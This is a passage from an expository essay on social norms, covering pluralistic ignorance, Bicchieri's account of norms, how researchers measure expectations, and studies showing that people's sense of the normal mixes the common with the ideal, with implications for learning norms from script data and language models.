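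Some of the movement toward the average may have had nothing to do with the notes. A household can fall below the average because its residents were away for a few days, and its use will rise when they return. That would affect both groups of low users, so the best evidence that the happy face had an effect is the gap between their increases. A rough calculation from the reported statistics suggests that this gap could easily be chance in the first week and was barely significant over the following three weeks. Schultz and colleagues tested each group against its own starting point but reported no test of the gap. The face also expressed the approval of a few researchers rather than the neighbors, so it is only a stand-in for an injunctive norm.

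### When people misjudge what others approve of

In these experiments the researchers drew attention to one norm or the other. In ordinary life people often have to work out what others approve of, and a whole population can get it wrong. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where most members of a group privately hold one opinion but believe that most of the others hold a different one.

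Prentice and Miller (1993) asked American college students how comfortable they were with drinking on campus and how comfortable they thought the average student was. Students rated themselves less comfortable than both the average student and their own friends. Unless they misreported their own feelings, they were overestimating how comfortable others were, because the average student's comfort is the average of everyone's own ratings. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) describes these results and an earlier survey with a similar pattern. Fewer than 20 percent of the students in that survey chose one of the two most permissive statements about drinking as their own view, but more than 60 percent chose one of them as the general view on campus.

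Schroeder and Prentice also studied new students at Princeton. On a scale from 1 to 11, the students rated their own comfort with drinking at 6.98 and the average student's at 7.76. So they did not object to drinking, but had more doubts about it than they thought others had. In their second week on campus, some of the students discussed this misperception in groups, while others discussed how to make responsible decisions about alcohol. Four to six months later, the first group reported an average of 3.1 drinks a week and the second 5.05, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Better estimates of the average student's comfort can't explain the difference, because the estimates moved closer to students' own ratings by similar amounts in both groups. Schroeder and Prentice suggest that students felt less pressure to conform once they knew that others had doubts too.

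Students also misjudge the descriptive norm. Hobart and William Smith Colleges' *Students overestimate alcohol abuse* reports on research with more than 75,000 students at 130 colleges and universities, most of whom overestimated how much their peers drank. Michael Haines, one of the researchers, explains that students judge by the few drinkers who are most visible.

Misperception can also make an act seem less approved than it is, as it did in Saudi Arabia. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men attended in groups of 30 from the same area, and each knew about half of his group on average. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then asked the men to guess how many others in the room had agreed, with a prize for the closest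 guess, and the average guess was 63 percent.

Some men might have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this in a national survey of about 1,500 married men. Of those asked directly, 82 percent agreed with the statement about women's work. Others saw a list of statements and reported only how many they agreed with, and the list included the statement about women's work for only some of these men. The difference between the two groups' average counts put support at 80 percent without revealing anyone's opinion. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students at a Riyadh university, largely confirms that people underestimate support for women's work, but it found a markedly different pattern for questions about the effect of that work on the family.

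Bursztyn and colleagues then told half the participants in Riyadh how their group had actually answered. Every man could choose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had not heard the results, 23 percent chose the service, compared with 32 percent of those who had. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the others. Employment outside the home was 9.4 percent among the informed men's wives and 7.4 percent among the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The results the men heard covered only approval of women working, not how many wives worked.

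An observer who saw only behavior would have misjudged approval in both countries. Seeing American college students drink together, the observer would conclude that they were happy with it. In the Saudi national survey, only 4 percent of the men had a wife working outside the home, so the observer would conclude that most men were against it. Drinking was more common than private opinion would suggest, and women working outside the home was much rarer. The students and the Saudi men knew their own opinions but still misjudged their peers, partly because people kept their doubts to themselves. Saudi men who rarely discussed women working outside the home with friends and relatives misjudged them far more than men who often did.

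Behavior reveals something about what people believe others approve of, and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri includes such beliefs in her definition of a social norm. But the fact that few wives work outside the home is weak evidence of what their husbands believe. A wife may not want such a job, or employers may not offer her one. A man who thinks women should be allowed to work also may not want his own wife to.

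### Which norm a script contains

A script built from event frequencies contains, at best, a descriptive norm. It shows what people do, to the extent that their stories are accurate, but not whether anyone minded. The stories can also contain traces of an injunctive norm, as when a character apologizes or looks embarrassed, or when others blame or praise what someone did. Visitors to the Petrified Forest, for example, mailed back a large pile of stolen wood, often with profusely apologetic letters. The letters would not change a count of thefts, but they show that some of the thieves knew, or came to feel, that they had done something others would condemn.

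Reactions can also distinguish acts that are equally frequent. In the invented pharmacy stories, one person gives up a place in line to someone in pain, and another pushes in front of somebody. Each act occurs once. If the person in pain says thank you and the people in line glare at the one who pushed, a reader can tell which act people approve of. A single story is weak evidence, though, and the finished script would probably leave out both the acts and the reactions.

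A program that only counts events will misuse a reaction that is common enough to stay in the script. If 12 of the 30 customers who double-park apologize to the driver they have trapped, the apology becomes an event with a frequency of 0.12. Under the first Quixote rule, an agent would earn 3.0 for double-parking and another 1.2 for apologizing. The apology would therefore increase the total reward for double-parking, even though it is the clearest sign in the stories that double-parking is wrong.

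A better program could compare how often people apologize after different acts. Apologies would follow 40 percent of the double-parkings and few, if any, of the payments. But the program would need information about what an apology means, which the counts don't contain. It would also make mistakes, because people apologize for harmless things. A customer who asks the pharmacist several careful questions about a new medicine may say sorry to everyone waiting. And many stories contain no reactions, especially when researchers have asked for a plain list of steps, or when people keep their opinions to themselves as the Saudi men did.

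### Approval, law and permissibility

Injunctive norms differ from laws, although people can suffer for breaking either. A law is a rule that a state adopts and enforces, and it may not match public opinion. Until 2011, Saudi law required a woman to have a guardian's permission before taking a job. In a nationally representative survey from 2010 and 2011, which Bursztyn and colleagues cite, 77 percent of men supported women working outside the home, although a man could hold that view and still want a say in his wife's decision. After the law changed, many firms still asked for permission, so inferring either the law or those firms' behavior from the other would have led to a mistake.

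Moral permissibility is harder to distinguish from approval, partly because of how psychologists describe injunctive norms. In 1990, Cialdini and colleagues wrote that these norms "specify what ought to be done", but they used "ought" to mean what a group thinks people should do, whether or not the group is right.

If 20 percent of the men in the Saudi surveys had supported women's work, instead of 87 percent, the injunctive norm among them would have been the opposite. A woman who took a job would still have wronged nobody, and her claim to decide for herself would have been just as strong. She would have had more disapproval to fear, which might have been a good reason to stay at home, but a risk of punishment does not make an act wrong. The percentage also describes only the people surveyed, who in Riyadh were young married men. The women whose work was in question might have given a different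 figure.

Even an accurate measure of approval therefore cannot settle what is permissible, although whether people approve is one of the relevant facts. If a family finds it insulting when guests wear shoes in the house, a guest who knows this has a reason to take them off, because keeping them on would hurt the family's feelings. A guest with an injured foot may have a better reason to keep them on, even if everyone in the room disapproves.

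## Social norms as expectations about others

Descriptive and injunctive norms are facts about a group, but people deciding how to behave can usually only guess at them. Bicchieri bases her theory of social norms on these guesses in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She defines a social norm as a rule that people prefer to follow as long as they think that others follow it and that others believe they should follow it too. Counting the customers who wait in line at a pharmacy does not show whether they would still wait if they expected everyone else to push.

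### The conditions for a social norm

The book's first chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, contains the definition. A rule is a social norm in a population if enough of its members meet two conditions:

- Contingency: the person knows that the rule exists and that it applies to this kind of situation.
- Conditional preference: the person prefers to follow the rule, provided she believes that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think she should (a normative expectation). For some people, the normative expectation has to include a possible reward or sanction.

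The contingency condition ties a rule to a kind of situation. A norm of returning favors may not cover a gift that was really a bribe, and a norm of revenge usually doesn't cover an accidental death. At the pharmacy, a customer who only wants to know where the aspirin is may think the rule about waiting in line doesn't apply to her.

People usually form empirical expectations by watching what others do. When behavior is private, they have to infer it from its consequences, which can mislead them. Bicchieri gives the example of a rule against sex before marriage. If unmarried couples take precautions, few pregnancies result, and the public may go on believing nearly everyone obeys the rule.

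In a normative expectation, "should" refers to an obligation and not just to good sense. Someone's friends may think she should put her savings into shares, as they have, but if she doesn't, they will only consider her overcautious. People in a line think she owes it to them to wait her turn. She may wait because she accepts that demand as reasonable, or only because she wants to please them or fears a scolding. If nobody could see her push in, she would still have a reason to wait only if she accepted the demand.

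The definition does not specify how many people are "enough". One customer may be willing to wait if half the others do, and another only if nearly all do. A norm can therefore exist without anyone following it. Suppose a rumor of a shortage brings a crowd to the pharmacy and everyone presses toward the counter. If most would have lined up had they expected the others to, the norm of waiting still exists among them, but they no longer have the empirical expectation that others will wait.

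Bicchieri limits social norms to situations where people's interests partly conflict, so that each person is tempted to break a rule that benefits everyone. Her standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Applied to two customers at a counter, her payoffs look like this, with the first customer's payoff first:

| | Second customer waits | Second customer pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **First customer waits** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
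| **First customer pushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other customer does, each gets more by pushing, but both would be better off if both waited. The book also proposes a formula for how a norm changes the choice, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Accounts of Social Norms*, restate. In words:

utility = own payoff − *k* × (the largest loss that a breach of the norm causes anyone other than the person who broke it)

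The number *k* measures how much a person cares about the norm. Suppose the norm is to wait if the other customer waits. Pushing past someone who is waiting reduces that person's payoff from 3 to 0, so the utility of pushing is 4 − 3*k*. Waiting has a utility of 3, so it is better than pushing when *k* is more than 1/3. But if the other customer pushes, pushing back is still the better reply. If both customers care enough about the norm, there are now two stable outcomes, one where both wait and one where both push. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. This fits a common result in experiments with repeated games of this kind, where cooperation starts high and drops sharply once some players defect.

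### Habit, convention, norm and moral rule

The same conditions distinguish several kinds of regular behavior that would look alike in a script. For each kind, the table shows what a customer's reason for acting depends on.

| Kind of behavior | Depends on what others do? | Depends on what others think one should do? | Pharmacy event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | No | No | Puts the medicine in a coat pocket |
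| Descriptive norm | Yes | No | Picks the cough syrup that other customers are buying |
| Convention | Yes | No | Joins the line on the left of the counter |
| Social norm | Yes | Yes | Waits instead of pushing in |
| Moral rule | No | No | Pays for the medicine |

Bicchieri uses "descriptive norm" more narrowly than social psychologists, who apply the term to anything most people do. For her, people must also do it partly because others do, as when shoppers copy each other's choice of cough syrup. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but this is not a descriptive norm in her sense because each of them would wear one anyway to keep warm.

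A convention also depends on what others do, but everyone involved wants to coordinate. A shopper who sets a fashion may not care whether anyone follows it, whereas two people forming a line both need it to start in the same place. Traders on a stock exchange floor use shared finger signals because they also need to coordinate. A trader who makes up her own signals fails to trade, but the others don't condemn her.

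Bicchieri holds that whether a rule is social or moral depends on people's attitude to it. Paying for medicine is a moral rule only for a customer who would pay even if everybody else left without paying. For a customer who pays because other people do and would think badly of her if she didn't, paying is a social norm. Bicchieri concedes that even moral commitments can give way, as the testimonies of concentration camp survivors and SS officers show, but argues that under normal conditions other people's obedience is not a good reason to obey a moral rule.

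This classification describes motives, so it doesn't determine what is permissible. A man who would avenge an insult to his family regardless of what anyone else did or thought follows an unconditional rule, which may lead him to murder. A social norm can also require an injustice. Bicchieri and Sontuoso cite the economist Kenneth Arrow's models of job discrimination, in which social norms keep employers from hiring workers from a racially excluded group, even though the employers could profit by doing so.

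Behavior can also move from one row to another while its frequency stays the same. People may avoid smoking in company before they start to disapprove of those who don't, and smokers then face blame. Bicchieri describes a similar change in the binding of girls' feet in China. It may have begun with a court dancer, and it became a condition of marriage, so families that refused risked ostracism.

### Two pharmacies with the same script

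At each of two more hypothetical pharmacies, one in the north of a city and one in the south, 90 of every 100 customers stand well back from the counter while someone else talks to the pharmacist. Researchers who collected stories from both places would find the same events in the same order and with the same frequencies, and a program would learn the same script from each set.

Pharmacy customers in both the north and the south stand back from the counter, but only the southern customers have a social norm. Northern customers stand back because the heater is by the door, and nobody there minds being overheard. Southern customers would rather stand close enough to catch the pharmacist's eye, but each believes that the others keep their distance and think nobody should listen to a stranger's medical problems.

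One way to tell whether a pattern is a norm is to watch what happens when somebody breaks it. If a customer in the north stands right next to another, people may wonder why she isn't cold. If she does the same in the south, the pharmacist stops talking, somebody in the line mutters, and she steps back and apologizes. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a similar contrast to distinguish rules from habits.

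Researchers could also change what people expect, for example by telling regular customers that most people now stand right at the counter. Customers in the north would stay by the heater. In the south, those who kept their distance only because nearly everyone did would move forward, and others would follow once they saw this. Moving the heater next to the counter would instead draw the northern customers forward and leave the southern ones where they were.

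A social norm should pass both tests: people react when someone breaks it, and they change their own behavior when their expectations about others change. People also react when someone breaks a moral rule, so a reaction alone doesn't show that their own obedience depends on others. People who merely imitate each other also change when their expectations do, so a change alone doesn't show that anyone felt an obligation. The reaction test can still miss a social norm because, as Bicchieri notes, some have no sanctions.

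A script provides even less information about things people avoid doing. No customer in any of the 100 pharmacy stories reads another customer's prescription aloud, and none recites poetry. The first omission may reflect a norm and the second only a lack of interest, but both acts have a frequency of zero. Bicchieri makes the general point that when nobody does something, an observer cannot tell whether a rule forbids it without asking what people believe.

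Her most striking example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's description of the Ik, a starving people in Uganda. According to Turnbull, they mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbor could offer help and claim a favor in return, and they hunted alone to avoid meeting anyone with whom they had to share. Other researchers have since disputed his account, but such a society is possible. A script of its daily life would contain solitary hunting and no sharing, so a reader would probably conclude that it had no norm of sharing, even though people hunted alone because of that norm.

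### When what people do conflicts with what they approve

The definition requires two expectations, which usually agree. In *Do the Right Thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) made them conflict in a dictator game, where one player, the dictator, decides how to split some money with a second player who has no say.

Before they chose, some dictators learned what most players in an earlier session had done, and others learned what most earlier players said one ought to do. In each case, some groups heard that the majority favored generosity and others that it favored selfishness. Other groups received both kinds of information. When the messages did not conflict, both kinds changed what dictators expected and what they gave. When one message favored generosity and the other selfishness, only the information about behavior affected their choices. Dictators' expectations about what others would do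 predicted their own decisions, and once Bicchieri and Xiao controlled for these, expectations about what others thought right had no significant effect.

The definition predicts this for a norm of sharing. Dictators who prefer to share only if others do will stop when they learn that others have kept the money, no matter how many people say that sharing is right. But the lack of a significant effect doesn't show that opinions had no influence. Opinions also have little chance to influence behavior in the dictator game, since the second player can't object. A message about behavior may also convey some information about opinion, because a dictator who hears that most people shared could reasonably conclude that most people think one should.

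Opinion had more influence in other experiments that Bicchieri and Sontuoso review. In one, advice from a group of uninvolved people about what dictators ought to do affected the dictators' choices. In another, by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez, the second player could refuse an offer. The first player could split ten dollars equally, take eight and offer two, or let a coin toss decide between the two divisions. Most participants believed that most others considered both the equal split and the coin toss fair. First players chose the coin most often when the second player would know they had done so. When the second player would see only the final division, first players most often took the eight dollars directly. Many players seem to have respected the shared idea of fairness mainly when the other player could tell if they ignored it.

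Bribery is a familiar case of such a conflict outside the laboratory. Bicchieri describes a society where bribing officials is illegal and many people condemn it, but it is widespread and tolerated. Knowing that someone condemns bribery is not enough to predict whether she will pay a bribe. She might gladly refuse if others did, but if she expects them to pay, refusing may only make her wait longer for a permit. A norm against bribery can exist among such people even though hardly any of them follow it.

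Suppose 70 of 100 stories about getting a building permit include a payment to the official. A script learner would treat the bribe as a normal step, and the first version of Quixote would give it a reward of 7.0. The reward would be the same whether applicants paid with disgust or saw the payment as an ordinary fee. It would also be the same if the official's colleagues expected him to collect bribes and share them, and shunned him if he refused. In that case, taking bribes would be a social norm among officials, though the rest of the population might still despise it.

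These differences affect how the practice might be stopped. If applicants pay reluctantly, good evidence that others have begun to refuse might be enough to change their behavior. If officials punish an honest colleague, a reformer would also have to change what officials expect of each other. The harm corruption does is not enough to end it, because a person who stops taking part on her own ends up worse off and changes little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a model by Bicchieri and John Duffy in which a society whose members come and go can cycle between honest and corrupt norms without settling on either.

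### How researchers measure expectations

To test whether a norm exists, researchers have to separate three beliefs: what a person thinks she should do, what she thinks others will do, and what she thinks others believe she should do. Erte Xiao and Bicchieri asked about the last two in an experiment with a trust game, in which an investor can send money to a trustee, who then decides how much to send back. Bicchieri and Sontuoso report that the researchers asked participants how much others in their role would transfer, what their partner thought they would do, and how much their partner believed they should transfer.

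In one version, both players began with the same amount, and most trustees returned some of the money. In the other, the investor began with twice as much as the trustee, so a trustee who kept the whole transfer made the two players equal, and most trustees returned nothing. Keeping the money could look like greed because it served the trustees' own interests, but it also followed a rule that others endorsed. When Bicchieri and Hugo Mercier asked uninvolved people to judge the second version, those people agreed with the trustees that equality was more appropriate than returning the favor.

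People don't always answer such questions carefully or honestly. Researchers can pay for accurate guesses about others because they can check the guesses against what others did or said. The economists who surveyed Saudi men, for example, offered a prize for the closest guess. But researchers can't pay people for sincerity about their own opinions, because they have no record to check the answers against. People may therefore give the answer that makes them look good, a threat to Bicchieri and Xiao's method that Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough (2024) examine in *Measuring Norms*. If they do, the next step is affected too, because a participant who correctly guesses their answers is predicting what they will admit to rather than what they believe.

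The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber describe an action, such as keeping all the money in a dictator game, and ask people to rate how socially appropriate it is. Participants earn money if their rating matches the one most others give, so someone who privately approves of keeping the money but thinks most people condemn it does best to rate it as inappropriate. Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe this as a coordination game and report that Krupka and Weber used the ratings to predict how other people would behave in several versions of the dictator game.

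However, the payment rewards raters for agreeing, even if they agree on the wrong thing. If raters at the invented pharmacy see that 30 of 100 customers double-park, they may expect each other to call it acceptable because it is common. Their ratings would then match, everyone would collect the money, and the researchers would have measured typicality. The method also reproduces any mistake that raters share about each other's opinions. This helps predict behavior, because people act on what they believe others think, but it means the ratings can't show what the group actually approves of.

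People's answers about their beliefs don't directly show that a preference is conditional, because that depends on what they would do if their expectations were different. Bicchieri suggests asking a habitually honest person whether he would keep telling the truth in a world of liars, but he may never have considered it, and his answer may poorly predict what he would do. An experiment that changes people's expectations and then observes their choices, as the dictator game did, provides better evidence.

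### Norms as attitudes or as sanctions

Some philosophers think Bicchieri's definition gives too much weight to behavior. In *Explaining Norms* (2013), Geoffrey Brennan, Lina Eriksson, Robert Goodin and Nicholas Southwood argue that norms rest on normative attitudes, such as the judgment that people must not take bribes and the readiness to disapprove of those who do. If enough members of a group have such attitudes and know that others share them, the group has a norm, even if few comply.

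The two accounts agree about many cases of bribery, since Bicchieri also allows that a norm can exist when nobody follows it. They disagree about people who sincerely condemn bribery but would pay whatever others did. These people have the attitude, which is enough for a norm according to Brennan and his co-authors, but they lack the conditional preference that Bicchieri requires. The attitude account seems closer to ordinary speech here. Someone who pays a bribe and feels ashamed seems to have broken a norm, and it would be odd to say that no norm existed because her compatriots are weak-willed.

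The attitude account has more trouble with rules that people follow against their own convictions. Bicchieri suggests that many Muslim women may dislike wearing a veil and see no duty to wear one, but each may believe that most others consider it her duty. If all of them were mistaken about each other, then on the attitude account they would have no norm, only a shared false belief that they had one. On Bicchieri's account they would have a norm, and it would explain why they all wear the veil. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that, according to experiments in psychology and economics, people's behavior depends on shared normative beliefs rather than personal ones. This is a good reason to prefer her account for predicting behavior, but a weaker reason to think that her conditions capture everything people mean by a norm.

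Other researchers define norms by what happens to those who break them. *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Joel Leibo and colleagues, treats a norm as a pattern of sanctioning. Later work applies this idea to what language models can learn from people's reactions. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the sociologist James Coleman held similar views in the 1980s. For Axelrod, a norm exists where people regularly act in a certain way and others punish those who don't.

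The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several objections to these earlier versions. People often follow norms when nobody could catch them, as when a traveler leaves a tip at a roadside diner she will never visit again. Punishing someone also takes effort and can be risky, so each bystander would rather leave it to somebody else. Axelrod answered that groups also punish those who fail to punish. In his simulations, cooperation collapsed without such punishment and became stable with it. But the same problem recurs, because someone then has to punish the people who neglect that second duty.

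Another objection is that a sanction has to be recognizable as one. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player can punish a partner for defecting only by defecting in return. An observer who sees two defections can't tell from the moves alone which one was the punishment. Similarly, a customer who is pushed aside at the pharmacy may push back, and a record of the shoves would not show who was enforcing the rule.

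A defender of the sanction account can reply that sanctions can be informal or mild, such as a raised eyebrow, and that a traveler who tips at the diner may have learned to tip from years of such reactions elsewhere. This makes the account more plausible, but if every possible or remembered reaction counts as part of the pattern, researchers can no longer identify a norm just by watching how people treat each other.

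A script learner should record different things about the 30 customers who double-park, depending on the account. On the attitude account, the learner should record whether people think trapping another driver is wrong and know that others agree. If nearly everyone does, including the 30, there is a norm against double-parking and almost a third of customers break it. On Bicchieri's account, the learner should also record what the customers expect of each other and whether the 30 would use the car park if they thought everyone else did. On the sanction account, the learner should record how often drivers who double-park get honked at or angrily complained to, compared with drivers who park legally.

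Reactions are the easiest of these to collect, since an observer can see them without asking anyone, and some stories already include them. Short stories about errands rarely include attitudes and expectations, so researchers would have to ask about them separately. Without those answers, a learner could not tell whether a glare expressed moral disapproval or impatience.

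## How people's sense of what is normal mixes the usual with the ideal

Researchers who collect scripts ask people how an activity usually goes, and some later ask whether particular acts are acceptable. In both cases, they rely on people to separate what is usual from what is good. Experiments on the word "normal" suggest that people often mix the two. What they call normal depends partly on what they think is common and partly on what they think is ideal, so normality differs from both frequency and approval.

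### Normal amounts

In *Normality* (2017), Bear and Knobe asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third of the participants guessed the average amount, a third gave the ideal amount, and a third said what amount was normal. Nobody answered more than one kind of question, so participants could not fit a normal amount to an average they had just given. These are some of the mean answers:

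| Quantity | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4.00 | 2.34 | 3.03 |
| Hours of exercise a week | 5.37 | 7.31 | 6.77 |
| Lies told a week | 24.25 | 2.75 | 8.43 |
| Percentage of students who cheat on an exam | 34.64 | 3.50 | 15.97 |
| Computer crashes a month | 4.78 | 0.50 | 1.60 |
| Minutes a doctor is late | 17.78 | 3.97 | 18.47 |
| Money cheated on taxes | 604.56 | 136.45 | 636.60 |

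The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities. If the three answers came in random order, this would happen only a third of the time. In a regression across the quantities, both the average (weight 0.70) and the ideal (weight 0.33) predicted the normal amount.

The other six quantities, including the last two in the table, did not fit the pattern. When Bear and Knobe repeated the study with a larger sample, three of the six still did not fit. They concluded that something besides the average and the ideal must also affect what amount people call normal. The tax answers also show that disapproval does not always lower that amount.

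A normal amount is not the same as a permissible amount. Participants put the normal share of students who cheat on an exam at about 16 percent, but they surely did not mean that it is permissible for 16 percent of students to cheat. Watching four hours of television a day is well above the ideal, but it wrongs nobody.

Bear and Knobe ran two studies that avoided the word "normal", to check whether people just use it loosely. In one, 101 people judged whether various amounts were large or small. They began to call an amount of television large at 3.83 hours, so the average of four hours already counted as slightly large. The effect of the ideal was very weak here, with a weight of 0.04 against 0.97 for the average. It was much stronger in the second study, where 542 people rated descriptions of teachers, dogs, salads and other things. They rated a sweet grandmother who knits and tells stories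 as a better example of a grandmother than one who loves her grandchildren but sometimes gets grumpy, although they rated the grumpy one as more average.

### An invented hunting tool

People have different experiences of television and grandmothers, so Bear and Knobe invented a hunting tool, the "stagnar", to control what participants knew. They showed 302 people pictures of 100 stagnars for one second each, with a letter grade for how well each one worked. For each participant, they randomly chose which length earned the best grades. Afterwards, some participants adjusted a slider until the stagnar on the screen looked normal, and others until it looked average.

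The length participants chose for a normal stagnar depended on both the average length (a weight of 0.23) and the ideal length (0.32). When other participants set an average stagnar, their answers did not shift toward the ideal and, if anything, shifted slightly away from it, so those who chose a normal length had not just misremembered the average. Individual answers varied a great deal, though, and the average and the ideal together explained only 15 percent of the variation. Of the normal lengths, 47 percent fell between the average and the ideal.

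Another 389 people rated stagnars as large or small, and the ideal again affected their ratings. Bear and Knobe report that they looked at the data after 150 participants, found no significant effect of the ideal, and then recruited more people. That makes a false positive more likely, although they say they corrected for this and the final result was strong.

A stagnar's ideal length is good for hunting and has no moral significance. People dislike computer crashes without thinking that anyone has done wrong. The ideal that affects what people consider normal can therefore be moral, practical or just pleasant.

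### From common to good

Other researchers have told people how common something is and then asked how good it is. In *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) first used the implicit association test, in which people sort words as fast as they can using two keys. People tend to be faster when the concepts that share a key are linked in their minds. Participants strongly associated "common" with "moral". In further experiments, they inferred that people ought to do what is common, and also that people commonly do what they ought to. When recalling information, they also tended to confuse what is common with what people ought to do.

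Eriksson and colleagues define an injunctive norm as what one is morally obligated to do, which combines approval with obligation. Their results therefore don't show whether participants inferred only that common behavior is approved of or also that it is morally obligatory.

Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) propose in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic* that people use how common a behavior is as a shortcut for judging how moral it is. In their experiments, participants rated both selfish and generous behavior as more moral when it was common than when it was rare. Lindström suggests in a Karolinska Institutet press release (2017) that this could explain why moral attitudes change over time. But a selfish act can seem more moral than before and still seem wrong, so a higher rating does not necessarily mean that people consider the act permissible.

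Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024), in *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, measured approval and moral judgment separately. Across six studies with 2,671 participants, they described everyday behaviors and said that either 20 or 80 percent of the people present were doing them. In five of the studies, participants first rated, on 100-point scales, whether most people would approve of each behavior, how moral other people would think it was, and how moral they themselves thought it was. They then completed a filler task, such as ten trivia questions, and rated each behavior again, this time knowing the percentage.

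Participants who heard that a behavior was common raised all of these ratings, and those who heard that it was uncommon lowered them by a smaller amount. Participants changed their view of what others find moral more than they changed their own moral judgment. That is reasonable, since what people do is better evidence of what they approve of than of what is right. These studies do not address whether it is good evidence of either.

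Ratings also moved more for conventions (keeping quiet in a library) and matters of fairness (cheating on a test) than for harmful acts (stealing a coworker's lunch) and personal preferences (wearing socks with sandals). Deutchman and colleagues had predicted this from Bicchieri's theory, since neither moral rules nor preferences depend on what others do. Stealing a lunch is unfair as well as harmful, so in the last study they added acts that were more purely harmful, such as mocking someone to their face.

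These results have limits. The size of the effect varied considerably between studies, so the researchers pooled the data. Participants came from an online labor market. From the third study onward, they rated only negative behavior, because ratings of good behavior were near the top of the scale. The results therefore provide more evidence about how people excuse common faults than about how they judge rare kindness.

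Evidence from outside the laboratory covers more countries but cannot establish cause. *The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses European Values Study data from more than 35,000 people in 31 countries, who rated how frequent and how justified eight questionable behaviors were, including cheating on taxes and having casual sex. People who thought a behavior was more frequent tended to find it more justified, and each person tended to be more lenient about the behaviors they thought were more frequent. The link was stronger among less religious people, perhaps because religious people take more of their moral views from religious authorities. But moral views could also influence perceived frequency, since someone who sees nothing wrong with cheating on taxes may assume that others feel the same and do it too. The survey was also European, so it provides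 little evidence about people elsewhere.

### Children and harmless departures

Children also infer that uncommon behavior is wrong, even when it harms nobody. Steven Roberts, Susan Gelman and Arnold Ho told children that members of a particular group always eat orange berries. As Bear and Knobe report, the children inferred that it would be wrong for a member to eat a different kind. Deutchman and colleagues cite further work by Roberts that finds this kind of inference by the age of four. They also cite Tworek and Cimpian (2016), who found that people generally tend to infer what ought to be from what is common.

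In some related experiments, the adults' wording may have suggested a rule. An adult who introduces a game by saying "this is how daxing goes" might be describing the game or telling children how it should be played. But even children who only watched an adult do something confidently have protested when someone else did it differently. Children also copy steps that don't help reach a goal, and object when others leave those steps out.

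Bear and Knobe suggest that normality might explain these inferences. Children may conclude that eating orange berries is normal for the group, and their idea of the normal may already include some idea of the good. If their ideas of what is common and what is right were entirely separate, it would be puzzling that learning about one changed the other. In the Gulf News article *Caught in the normalisation trap*, the two researchers argue that as Donald Trump keeps doing things that people would once have found outlandish, those acts will come to seem more normal and therefore less bad.

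This explanation is plausible, but the experiments in *Normality* did not test it. They changed what was ideal and measured what seemed normal, and the paper acknowledges that they did not examine the opposite direction. The results from children also fit a simpler explanation, that a child assumes a group has some reason for always doing the same thing.

### Two errors in script data

A person who describes how a pharmacy visit normally goes may leave out common faults. Suppose 100 writers each describe a visit in a town where 30 percent of customers double-park and trap another driver. In Bear and Knobe's first study, the rate of cheating on exams that people considered normal was slightly less than half the rate they considered average. If the writers reduced double-parking by the same proportion, it would appear in about 14 stories instead of 30. Bower and colleagues' cut-off of 25 percent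 would then exclude it from the script. The first Quixote rule has no cut-off, so an agent would still receive a reward of 1.4 for double-parking.

Leaving out double-parking makes the script a less accurate record of behavior, though perhaps a better source of good examples. But the same script would probably also leave out a card reader that fails, because people think of mishaps as abnormal too, and the rare customer who gives up a place in line. A learner could not tell which of the three was left out because people disapprove of it.

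Participants in the studies of normality judged amounts and examples rather than stories, so we can only guess how much this effect changes scripts. Scripts clearly still include some faults, since the students in the 1979 study listed daydreaming as a normal part of a lecture. Researchers could reduce the problem by asking writers to describe their most recent visit, or to estimate how many customers in 100 double-park. The participants who set an average stagnar did not shift it toward the ideal, which suggests that such wording helps.

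The opposite error arises when researchers ask whether an act is acceptable and people answer whether it is usual. This makes common wrongs seem more acceptable than they are and harmless but unusual acts seem less so. Frazier and colleagues invited this error by asking about "surprising" behavior. Deutchman and colleagues' results suggest that the error would be smaller for double-parking, at least if respondents think of the trapped driver and not just of parking customs.

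Together, the two errors can make frequency seem a better guide to approval than it is. If researchers compare a script with workers' labels and find that nearly every common event is acceptable, part of that match may exist only because the writers left out common faults and the workers excused those that remained. A fairer test would measure how often each act occurs by observation and ask workers to judge it without telling them its frequency, though they would still bring their own beliefs about how common it is.

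### Language models and an invented hobby

Researchers can also get descriptions of everyday life from a language model, which produces each answer by choosing among possible continuations according to their probabilities. In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) found that these answers reflect the frequencies the model has learned but also shift toward an ideal.

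Their main test resembles the one with the stagnar. They told GPT-4 about an invented hobby called "glubbing" and listed the hours that 100 people spent on it, drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. Each number had a grade from A+ to D-. In one version more hours earned better grades, in another fewer hours earned better grades, and in a control version the best grades went to numbers near the mean. They then asked the model either to give the average or to "pick a sample number of glubbing hours", and repeated each version 100 times.

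| Best grades went to | Mean reported average | Mean number picked |
|---|---|---|
| More hours | 44.94 | 46.72 |
| Fewer hours | 44.99 | 36.50 |
| Hours near the mean | 45.01 | 44.95 |

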